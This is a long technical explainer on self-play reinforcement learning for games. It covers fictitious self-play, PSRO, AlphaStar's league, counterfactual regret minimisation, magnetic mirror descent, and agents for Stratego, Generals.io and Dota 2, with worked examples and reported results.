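The simplest remedy is to save old versions and train against a random one each time, a method called fictitious self-play. Suppose version 1 plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, and each new version plays the best response to the whole pool of earlier versions, switching moves if there is a tie. Version 2 plays paper. Version 3 also plays paper because, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, paper averages 0.5 against one rock and one paper, while scissors averages 0. Versions 4 to 6 play scissors, and version 7 returns to rock.

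The newest version still cycles through rock, paper and scissors, but the mix of moves in the pool evens out. After nine versions the pool holds four rocks, two papers and three scissors, and a best response gains an average of 0.11 points per game against a random member. After 99 versions the counts are 34, 32 and 33, and a best response gains only 0.01. The newest version always plays a single move and can be beaten every time, so the whole pool is more useful than its latest member. In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium.

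A uniform pool wastes games on opponents that the learner already beats. It can also hide a weakness, because a learner that beats 99 opponents and always loses to the hundredth still scores 99%. For AlphaStar, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses opponent B with probability

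f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]),

where A is the learner and the sum runs over the pool. One choice of f is (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, more strongly for larger p. The other is x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the learner's own strength and suits a learner that would otherwise lose every game. With three opponents and p = 2, the shares of games are:

| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Uniform | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
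|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 70% | 33% | 12% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 87% | 38% |

Prioritised pools are also used outside games. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated drones to catch an evading drone. Each side played half its episodes against the other's latest policy and half against older ones, weighted by (1 − x)², which made the policies more robust to different opponents.

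### Policy-space response oracles

A pool of past versions counts a strategy more heavily if training happens to produce it often. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, choose the mixture of opponents by calculation instead. The method starts with a small population of policies and repeats four steps:

1. Play every pair of policies and record the average results in a table.
2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the table, which gives each policy a probability.
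3. Train a new policy to beat opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

With rock alone in the population, the new policy is paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is always to play paper, so the next policy is scissors. The equilibrium of all three is the even mix, which nothing beats, so the process stops after two rounds of training. Real games need many more rounds, and the table of results between policies grows with the square of the population. A population of 900 has 404,550 pairs, and each pair needs enough games for a reliable average.

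Zhang and colleagues describe plain self-play, pools and PSRO as versions of one loop that differ mainly in how they choose opponents. PSRO becomes plain self-play if it always chooses the latest policy as the opponent.

Balduzzi and colleagues noticed that PSRO can stop too early. Once the population can reproduce the equilibrium, no new policy beats the mixture, even if the population would be poor at exploiting a weak opponent. Their variant takes each policy in the equilibrium mixture and trains it only against the policies it beats or ties. This keeps the population varied, because training rock to do better against paper makes it more like scissors.

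They tested the variant on Blotto, with ten coins to spread over three areas, and on a related game with continuous choices. For the same amount of training, it produced stronger populations than ordinary PSRO or a uniform pool, and plain self-play did worst. But plain self-play outputs a single agent, while the other methods output a population. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every version that self-play produced, it slightly beat both ordinary PSRO and the uniform pool at Blotto. So, at least in Blotto, part of the gain from these methods came from keeping the old policies.

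### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II tests these ideas at scale. In this real-time strategy game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight, mostly out of each other's sight. Each picks one of three races with different units. A ten-minute game involves thousands of actions, with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. AlphaStar first learned to imitate humans from 971,000 recorded games, and then trained for 44 days in a league, a group of agents with different jobs:

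| Agent | Opponents | Return to the human-imitating network |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents (3, one per race) | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players, mostly the hardest; 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
| Main exploiters (3) | Current main agents, or earlier versions of them when it wins less than 20% of games | After each copy joins the league |
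| League exploiters (6) | All past players, mostly the hardest | 25% of the time after a copy joins |

As the twelve agents trained, frozen copies of them joined the league, which grew to almost 900 players. A copy of an exploiter joined once the exploiter beat its targets in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit.

Exploiters exist because a main agent has to do well against every opponent. An early all-in attack may often beat one opponent but lose to most others, so a main agent has little reason to learn it and may never meet it in self-play. A main exploiter only needs to beat the main agents, so it can specialise in that attack until they learn to stop it. DeepMind (2019) compared this to a player who improves by practising with friends who try to expose the player's flaws.

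In 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top rank on the game's public server, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games didn't measure how it would fare against repeated attempts to exploit it.

To see which parts mattered, they ran shorter training experiments with one race on one map. They rated the agents on an Elo scale where a bot that does nothing has 0 and the game's built-in Elite bot about 600. Without exploiters, the choice of opponents gave these results:

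| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, chosen uniformly | 1,143 | About 70% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | About 70% |

Plain self-play produced almost as high a rating as the mixture, but the agent lost the ability to beat some of its own earlier versions. Training only against pools prevented this but was slow, presumably because it left out the close games against an equal opponent. The mixture also prevented this loss, without sacrificing the strength gained from self-play.

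Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A measure of how well the whole group of agents resists exploitation rose much more, from 6% to 35% and then 62%. Some of the gain in rating may come from the choice of test opponents, which included 20 league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training run. Human data mattered even more than the league, because without it the rating fell from 1,540 to 149, well below the built-in bot's.

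Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the finished league's agents for one race, where each of three agents beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 were made up entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main agents improved almost as they would in a game without cycles, while the exploiters supplied the variety.

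In 2023 Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent kept the league but gave each exploiter a goal to pursue, which made it much better at finding weaknesses. They also trained agents to model the opponent's strategy during a game.

### Top play without a league

AlphaZero reached superhuman chess and Go with one network that played only its latest version, so not every game needs a league. Unlike StarCraft, chess and Go have no hidden information, so the best play needs no bluffing or random choice. Search also catches many blunders during play, so the program starts higher up in the spinning-top picture.

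Results from 2026 are harder to explain this way. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game with hidden information and simultaneous moves. The agent used no human data or search and trained only against its current self. During a two-month test, it finished first in all ten weekly standings of the public one-against-one ladder. Straka and colleagues cite a similar superhuman result in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, also trained without exploiters, though it played some games against its past versions.

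Two differences between Generals.io and StarCraft might account for this. Generals.io has one kind of unit, while a StarCraft player takes minutes to build particular units that other units counter. Generals.io also has a public scoreboard showing each player's total land and army, so a player can often detect a change of plan and respond before the game is lost. Both features should leave less room for strategies that beat one another in a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors.

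Exploration is also easier in Generals.io than in StarCraft. Every strategy uses the same few moves, and each game starts on a new random map, which varies the positions much as dice do in backgammon. A StarCraft program that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more games when it first tries aircraft, and it would need a long, precise series of actions to discover that they can work. This helps explain why AlphaStar needed human games and specialised exploiters.

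Like QZero, the Generals.io agent trained with entropy regularisation, which makes sudden swings to a single strategy less likely. The deployed version also uses the average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training rounds. Once training was well under way, this averaged network beat the latest one by 65 Elo points on average. The developers suspect that averaging preserves skills against opponents the current network no longer meets, which is also one purpose of keeping a pool of past versions.

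None of these explanations has been tested directly. Straka and colleagues didn't train a league on Generals.io for comparison, so a league might still have made their agent stronger or harder to exploit. Their results do show that a game can have hidden information, simultaneous moves and long matches without needing a league.

### When one player runs out of choices

Self-play can also break down without going in circles. Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs on small games and then took away some of one player's moves halfway through. In the main test, on Kuhn poker, the first player could no longer bet or call, so it had to check and then fold to any bet. With fair play this player loses about 0.06 chips a hand. After the change it lost 0.93, and the loss settled within about four hands on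 average. When it could still choose between calling and folding, it lost 0.07. The result held across six learning algorithms, and restoring the moves reversed it.

Correct play leads to this large loss. A player who always folds to a bet loses the one-chip ante every time the opponent bets. The opponent's best strategy is therefore always to bet, and it sometimes doesn't here only because the training method makes some moves at random. Kujur shows that the collapsed state is a Nash equilibrium of the altered game, so self-play correctly solved a game that had become hopeless for one side.

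The paper also does not establish that more varied opponents help. Kujur reports that larger PSRO populations steadily reduce the damage, but the first player's loss grew with population size, from 0.28 a hand with a population of 3 to 0.42 with 5 and 0.60 with 15. All three losses are smaller than plain self-play's 0.93, possibly because PSRO's opponents were slower to learn to bet every time.

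## How does self-play work when players hide information?

When players hide information, self-play has to learn how often to make each move, as well as which moves are good. If a poker player bets only with strong cards, opponents learn to fold whenever that player bets. Programs find the right frequencies in two main ways. Some average their strategies from throughout training, because the latest strategy keeps swinging from one extreme to another. Others penalise large swings, so that the latest strategy settles down and can be used without averaging. The best-known poker programs used averaging, and the strongest programs for Stratego and Generals.io used penalties.

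### A bluff with three cards

Kuhn poker, the three-card game from the previous section, is small enough to show the problem. *Stable-Predictive Optimistic Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) gives the rules. The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player checks or bets another chip. After a bet, the second player either folds and loses one chip, or calls by adding a chip, and the higher card takes the pot. After a check, the second player can bet in the same way or show the cards.

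Suppose the first player always bets with the king, never bets with the queen and sometimes bluffs with the jack. The second player holds the queen and faces a bet. If the second player calls, they win two chips against a jack and lose two against a king.

| How often the first player bets a jack | Chance that the bettor holds the jack | Calling earns | Folding earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | −2 | −1 |
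| One time in three | 25% | −1 | −1 |
| Always | 50% | 0 | −1 |

The right reply to a bet depends on what the first player would have done with a card they may not hold. The value of bluffing with a jack likewise depends on what the second player would do with a queen. Checking with a jack loses one chip. Bluffing loses half a chip on average if the second player always folds queens, and two chips if they always call with them. So if the second player always folds queens, the first player should always bluff. The second player should then always call, and the first player should then never bluff, so the second player should go back to folding. This is another cycle like rock-paper-scissors. It stops when the first player bluffs with a third of their jacks and the second player calls with a third of their queens, because then neither gains by changing.

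### Why AlphaZero's search fails here

AlphaZero's search gives each position a value and chooses moves that lead toward the best one. But in poker, when the first player bets, the value of holding a queen depends on how often that player bluffs, which the opponent can't see from the table.

A program can guess the hidden card, search each guess as if the cards lay face up, and average the results, but this can overestimate what a player can earn. Suppose the first player bluffs with a third of their jacks, so three in four of their bets are with a king. With the cards face up, the second player calls the jack for +2 and folds to the king for −1, an average of −0.25. A player who can't see the card has to make the same choice in both cases and can average −1 at best. The search also never bluffs, because it assumes that the opponent can see the jack and will call.

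### Averaging: counterfactual regret minimisation

The classic solution uses regret, which is how much more an action would have earned than the player's actual strategy, added up over all rounds so far. Regret matching chooses each action in proportion to its regret and ignores actions with negative regret. In a rock-paper-scissors example in *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), the agent's regret for scissors is twice its regret for paper, so it is twice as likely to play scissors in the next round.

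Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, applies regret matching separately at every information set. An information set is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart, such as "I hold the queen and the other player has bet". In a shortened form of the notation in *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025), the value of action *a* at information set *I* is

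v(I, a) = Σ_h π₋ᵢ(h) · u(h, a),

where *h* runs over the situations in the set and u(h, a) is the player's average result after choosing *a* there. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's moves lead to *h*. It leaves out the player's own earlier choices, so the method judges every decision as if the player had been trying to reach it.

Let both players begin by choosing evenly between their two options everywhere, and take the queen facing a bet. Each deal has probability 1/6 and the first player bets half the time, so the weight is 1/12 for the jack and 1/12 for the king:

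- Folding: (−1 − 1)/12 = −1/6
- Calling: (2 − 2)/12 = 0
- The current even mix: −1/12

Calling has a regret of 0 − (−1/12) = +1/12 and folding has −1/12, so in round two the player always calls with a queen. Similarly, betting a jack has a regret of +1/8 and checking it has −1/8, so in round two the player always bluffs with a jack. But an opponent with a queen or a king now always calls, so a bluff loses two chips and a check loses only one, which adds 1/3 to the regret for checking. The totals become 3/24 for betting and 5/24 for checking, so in round three the player bluffs with a jack three times in eight.

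The strategies keep swinging like this, but their average settles. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) states that in a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret shrinks towards zero, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. A variant called CFR+, described in *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025), resets negative regret totals to zero, so a player returns to an action sooner once it starts to look good. With that change, the player in the example would bluff with the jack 3 times in 11 in round three.

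The full method has to visit every situation in the game and store a number for every action at every information set. Sampled versions save work by following only part of the game each round. In the Kuhn poker example from *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014), the program deals one of the six possible hands, then samples the players' moves.

Regret minimisation also gave poker programs a workable search method. DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus did so at a six-player table in 2019. During a hand, these programs solve the rest of the game again for every set of cards that the players might hold, which keeps bluffs and strong hands in proportion. The computation grows with the number of hidden possibilities, so this approach doesn't carry over to games with many more than the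 1,326 hands a hold'em player can have.

### Averaging with neural networks

A neural network can replace CFR's table of numbers, but it learns poorly if it is trained in the obvious way on sampled games. The program has to scale up the results of rare lines of play to make up for how seldom it sees them. If it plays a line once in a thousand games, it multiplies the result by a thousand, which makes the network's training targets noisy.

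*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) uses a different averaging method, called neural fictitious self-play. The method builds on fictitious self-play, but each agent has two networks instead of a pool of old ones. The first uses Q-learning to find a best response to the other agents. The second learns to imitate everything the first has done since training began, so it comes to play the agent's average strategy.

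Each agent plays its average strategy in 90% of games and its best response in the other 10%. If it played only the average, it would produce no new best-response moves for the averaging network to imitate. The best-response network learns from the latest 200,000 moves, while the averaging network learns from a uniform random sample of up to 2 million best-response moves from all of training. When Heinrich and Silver gave the averaging network only recent moves, training diverged.

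In Leduc poker, a six-card toy game, the method brought exploitability down to 0.06, compared with more than 2 for a player who moves at random. Ordinary deep Q-learning diverged in the same game. In limit Texas hold'em, the method approached the strength of the best programs of the time, which relied on poker expertise. But the method also has to train a second network, which always lags behind the one that is improving.

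### Regularisation: moving the reference policy

Regularisation aims to make the latest policy good enough to play. In Regularised Nash Dynamics, the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, each player has a reference policy ρ and pays a penalty for departing from it. The first step is to change the reward:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − α log(πᵢ(aᵢ) / ρᵢ(aᵢ)) + α log(πⱼ(aⱼ) / ρⱼ(aⱼ)).

Here *i* is the player, *j* the opponent, *r* the game's own reward and α the strength of the penalty. A player who chooses a move more often than the reference policy does loses reward, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. The second step is to train in this changed game until play settles at its single equilibrium, called the fixed point. The third step is to make the fixed point the new reference policy and start again.

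Matching pennies shows the effect. Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices agree, and the opponent wins if they differ. The equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. Start with a reference in which the matcher plays heads 80% of the time and the opponent 50%, and set α to 1. The successive fixed points are:

| Round | Matcher plays heads | Opponent plays heads |
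|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 51% | 33% |
| 3 | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 41% | 50% |
| 5 | 45% | 54% |

The players' strategies still cycle as each responds to the other, but each cycle is smaller than the last. After ten rounds, both are within about one percentage point of 50%.

Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used neural networks to carry out these steps at full scale in an agent called DeepNash. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. DeepMind (2022) explained that tree search doesn't scale to a game with this much hidden information, so DeepNash chooses moves directly from its network's output. It picks moves at random according to the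 network's probabilities, but drops the least likely ones so that it rarely blunders.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached the site's all-time top three. That result is limited evidence of how it compares with top human players, because most strong players had left Gravon by then and its opponents didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

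### Magnetic mirror descent

Magnetic mirror descent merges the training inside each round into a single update. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...*, define the next policy as the one that maximises

Σ_a π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t),

where q(a) is the estimated value of each move and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second term pulls the policy towards a fixed "magnet" ρ, usually an even mix of all moves. The third keeps it close to the current policy π_t, and η sets the size of the step. The solution is a simple formula:

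π_{t+1}(a) is proportional to [π_t(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(η q(a))]^(1/(1+αη)).

The magnet's strength and the step size have to match. In matching pennies, when both players are already close to the even mix, each update changes their distance from it as follows:

| Step size η | Magnet strength α | Change in distance per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | +0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | +0.3% |
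| 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.015% |

Without a magnet, the players spiral outwards. A strong magnet pulls them in, but in most games it also makes the final policy more random than the best play, so training has to weaken the magnet over time. The third row shows what happens if the steps don't shrink as the magnet weakens.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues proved that, with a fixed magnet, a version of the method converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium of the penalised game. In four small games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker, it was also competitive with CFR without averaging its strategies. They called it the first standard reinforcement learning algorithm to do so.

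### Seven thousand training runs

Magnetic mirror descent closely resembles the policy-gradient methods that most reinforcement learning already uses. PPO, the most popular of them, also limits the size of each update and usually includes a bonus for randomness. Game theorists had mostly used PPO as a weak baseline. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that PPO had lost those comparisons because it was poorly tuned, and in particular because its randomness bonus was too small.

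They wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five games with between 6 million and 27 million information sets. One is a version of Liar's Dice, a bidding game with hidden dice. The other four are two versions each of tic-tac-toe and three-by-three Hex, a game of connecting opposite edges, with the opponent's moves hidden. In the "abrupt" version, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn, while in the other the player tries again.

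The researchers compared seven methods. Three were generic policy-gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent, PPO and its variant PPG. The others were Regularised Nash Dynamics, neural fictitious self-play, PSRO (which builds on an older method called double oracle) and ESCHER, a neural version of CFR. For each game and method, the researchers tried 50 settings with three runs each, then repeated the best five settings with ten fresh runs so that lucky runs from the first stage couldn't inflate the final figures. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

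The three generic methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal to one another. Regularised Nash Dynamics and neural fictitious self-play matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER did poorly everywhere. PSRO found an exact equilibrium of Dark Hex in some runs but not in others with the same settings. Head-to-head games gave a similar ranking. The table shows the average result for magnetic mirror descent, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1:

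| Game | Against PPO | Against neural fictitious self-play | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

This is good evidence that a well-tuned generic method is a sensible first choice, but it doesn't show that the game-theoretic methods are worse in general. Four of the five games are closely related. The study tested the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, although dozens of newer variants exist. Exploitability still seemed to be falling at 10 million steps, so a slower method might catch up with more training. The generic methods may also have had an advantage because their default randomness bonus came from the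 2022 work on magnetic mirror descent, which had used two of these five games. Two of the study's researchers had developed that method. The research team published all its runs and code and asked others to look for better settings.

### Ataraxos

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned full-size Stratego from scratch for a few thousand dollars.

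Ataraxos plays against itself using two networks. The setup network arranges the 40 pieces one square at a time, and the move network plays the game from that arrangement. The results of the games train both networks.

The training is modeled on magnetic mirror descent. The move network's magnet is a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's moves at random. Over about 42,000 training rounds, the strength of the magnet falls from 0.05 to about 0.002. The learning rate stays at its maximum for the first 2,300 rounds, then drops to a twentieth of that maximum by about round 35,000. These schedules make the policy's entropy, or randomness, decline slowly and smoothly. When the researchers weakened the magnet too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but then its randomness collapsed, leaving it little capacity to learn and often making it easy to exploit.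 When they weakened it too slowly, the program never reached its potential.

After this training, a third network learns from the finished program's own games to guess the types of the opponent's hidden pieces. Self-play makes this easy, because the computer knows both sides. This belief network makes it possible to search in four steps:

1. Sample many possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, given everything the program has seen.
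2. Try every legal move in each arrangement, and let the move network play both sides for another 39 moves.
3. Average the value estimates of the positions that each move led to.
4. Adjust the move network's probabilities in favour of the better moves, and pick a move at random from the result.

The fourth step is one more update of magnetic mirror descent, applied only to the current decision:

π(a) is proportional to [e^(q̂(a)) · ρ(a)^0.002 · π_θ(a)^0.02]^(1/0.022),

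where q̂(a) is the average from step 3 and π_θ the move network's policy. Suppose the network and the magnet each rate two moves as equally likely, and the search finds that one is worth 0.02 more, which is one percentage point of winning chance. The program then plays that move about 2.5 times as often as the other. It doesn't simply play the better move every time, which would make its hidden pieces easier to read.

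This search avoids the flaw of searching with the cards face up, because the move network sees only what each player would see. It adds about 120 Elo points, from 2,095 to 2,218, far less than the 2,000 or more that search added to AlphaGo Zero. One reason is that the search imitates a single training step, so extra computing time soon stops helping. Removing the term that keeps the search close to the move network lowered the rating to 1,733, well below the 2,095 without search, because the search exploited quirks of its own move network that other opponents don't share.

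In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who is widely considered the best player in the game's history. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Its strategy was fixed, meaning its move probabilities never changed in response to him. Niemeijer knew this, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. He earned $100 for each win. If the two had been equal, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 matches, though these games weren't fully independent because Niemeijer was adapting. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against visitors.

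This is much stronger evidence than there was for DeepNash, although 20 games against one person can't rule out a weakness that a trained adversary would find. The two programs have never played each other. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues offered to build whatever a match needed, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

Stratego players noticed that Ataraxos puts strong pieces near the front more often than people do, and hides its flag in back corners that humans consider hard to defend. It uses some common bluffs sparingly and tries others that humans consider too risky. In one game against Niemeijer, it accepted a draw in the opening because it estimated that it was more likely to lose than win if play continued.

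The same method also produced a program that beat Niemeijer at Barrage, a faster version of the game in which each player has eight pieces. Without search, Ataraxos won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3. With search, it won 31, lost 14 and drew 5, even though he had already played 50 games against nearly the same program.

### Generals.io

Straka and colleagues trained their Generals.io agent by PPO, with a reward based only on the final win or loss. They left out magnetic mirror descent's penalty for moving away from the previous policy, because training was stable without it.

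On a full-size map, a program that moves at random almost never captures the enemy general, so it would learn nothing from wins and losses. Training therefore started with the two generals only two to six cells apart and moved them further apart each time the agent could beat a random player in at least 60% of games.

Straka and colleagues also tested which parts of the recipe mattered:

- **Filtering.** The agent trains only on the quarter of moves whose outcome differed most from the value estimate. This skips positions where the game is already decided. After 24 hours, runs that used such a filter were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of runs that used every move. For the same number of game turns, the results were about level, so the gain came mostly from faster training rounds.
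- **Extra rewards.** Rewarding the agent for holding more land and troops than its opponent put it about 150 points ahead after 24 hours and about 90 ahead after 48. In two of the four pairs of runs, the lead had disappeared by then. An earlier account, Straka's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026), described the opposite pattern, with extra rewards making training worse over time. The later test is more careful, so extra rewards probably do help when training is short.
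- **Schedules.** Three different ways of reducing the learning rate and the entropy bonus gave similar results, with one run each. This suggests that the exact shape of the schedule matters less than its range.

The amount of training may matter more than any of these. In Straka's earlier project, which had far less data, plain self-play settled on an all-out attacking style that good defenders could beat. He fixed this with extra rewards and a small pool of past versions of the agent, neither of which the newer agent needed.

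The agent also learned to guess at hidden information without specific training. One attention head in the network tends to focus on the area where the enemy general is hidden. After first contact, but before the agent had seen the general, this head focused on the correct three-by-three block on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The researchers didn't test whether the agent uses this signal to choose its moves.

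The October 2026 version of the paper gives the final scores against the two highest-rated humans. The agent beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu by 32 to 18. Straka's earlier account gives a combined 199 to 70, a count from partway through the matches. If the agent and shimatetsu were equally strong, the agent would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time, so that result is much less certain than the one against Mithraaaa. Both opponents knew they were playing a bot, and its weights never changed. Mithraaaa had 256 games to find a weakness, over twelve times as many as Niemeijer had against Ataraxos, and still lost almost three in four.

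## How do whole teams learn by playing other teams?

Teams learn much as single players do, by playing copies of themselves and making the moves that led to better results more likely. Team games add two difficulties. First, the team shares one result, so a player can lose because of a teammate's mistakes or win without contributing. This makes it hard to work out what each player contributed, a problem called credit assignment. Second, each player's teammates are also still learning, so a move that failed earlier in training may work later.

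An invented game shows how a team can get stuck when teammates adapt to each other. Two teammates each choose to attack or hold back. The team earns 1 if both attack, loses 0.5 if only one does, and gets 0 if neither does. If a player's teammate attacks with probability *p*, attacking earns 1.5p − 0.5 on average and holding back earns −0.5p, so attacking is better only when *p* is above 1/4. If both players start out attacking one time in ten, they will learn to stop attacking altogether. Neither can then gain by changing alone, so they have reached a Nash equilibrium, but it is worth 0, while the one where both attack is worth 1. In two-player zero-sum games all equilibria are worth the same, so players can't get stuck in a worse one.

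Most team systems ease both problems by giving the learning algorithm more information than the players have. In *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), Li, Ji and colleagues find that the usual arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the value estimate can draw on everything that happens in the game, but in a match each player acts only on what it can see.

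### OpenAI Five's design

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five defend bases at opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, who collects gold, buys items and fights, and a team wins by destroying a building in the enemy base. In August 2017 an OpenAI bot beat top professionals at a one-against-one version. In *More on Dota 2* (2017), OpenAI called the full game "an ocean of complexity" and proposed to start by imitating 5.8 million recorded expert games.

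OpenAI Five, the program that eventually played the full game, learned by self-play instead (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). It chooses an action about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. Five copies of one 159-million-weight network control the five heroes. Each copy has its own memory and an input that identifies its hero.

Teammates in Dota 2 share their vision, so the five copies receive almost identical information. The copies also share part of what they compute, because the network takes the largest value across all five for a quarter of the numbers in each hero's summary of the game. OpenAI Five is therefore more like one player controlling five heroes than five players who have to communicate. Because the copies share weights, whatever one hero learns reaches the other four at the next update.

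A single reward at the end of 20,000 decisions is a very weak signal, so the designers added rewards for events that players generally consider good or bad. A win is worth 5, destroying a tower 2.25 to 4.5, and gaining 100 gold 0.6, while a hero loses 1 for dying. The program then subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. If a hero earns 1 while the enemies average 0.3, the hero receives 0.7. This keeps the game zero-sum. Without the subtraction, both teams could score well by collecting gold and leaving each other alone.

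Heroes grow much stronger as a game goes on, so late events would produce most of the reward. To prevent this, the program multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. After half an hour, the reward for a tower is about a fifth of its original value.

OpenAI Five learned by PPO, the policy-gradient method that the Generals.io agent also used. The horizon setting controls how far ahead rewards count towards a decision, and the developers raised it from one minute to 14 minutes during training. When they continued training an already skilled version with different horizons, longer ones gave higher win rates, up to the longest they tested, 6 to 12 minutes.

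### Team spirit

Some rewards go to the whole team and others only to the hero who earned them. A setting called team spirit, written τ, controls how much the heroes share:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is what hero *i* earned, ρ̄ the average over the five heroes and rᵢ what the hero receives. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the others nothing, so that the average is 0.2:

| Team spirit τ | The hero who earned it | Each of the other four |
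|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The team's total is always 1, so τ changes only how the reward is divided among the heroes. With τ at 1, each hero's reward depends mostly on what the other four did. A beginner who lands a good hit may receive a negative reward because a teammate died across the map. With τ at 0, the feedback is clear, but heroes have no reason to help each other.

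A sacrifice shows why τ has to rise. Suppose a hero dies, losing 1 point of reward, so that its teammates can gain 3 between them. The team gains 2, or 0.4 per hero. The hero who died receives −(1 − τ) + 0.4τ, which is −0.72 when τ is 0.2 and positive only when τ is above about 0.71. A program trained with a low τ would learn to avoid this sacrifice, although it helps the team win.

The developers raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during the main run. In smaller tests, τ = 0 worked best at the very start of training, and τ = 0.5 was ahead by the time the agents could comfortably beat a simple scripted bot. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to work best later because it rewards exactly the team's goal, but they tested only early training.

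The Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon, caused trouble that may have had the same cause. A hero who dies drops it, and anyone can pick it up. In the main run, the developers introduced it after τ had reached 1, and it did no visible harm. In a later run that included it from the start, at lower settings of τ, the agents got worse once they began to use it, and they kept improving when the developers banned it. Berner and colleagues suspect that the rewards became too erratic to predict because such a valuable item could change hands.

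### Ten months of training and the match against OG

OpenAI Five's main run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Each older version had a score that set how often it appeared as an opponent. A version's score fell whenever the current version beat it, so the easiest opponents gradually stopped appearing.

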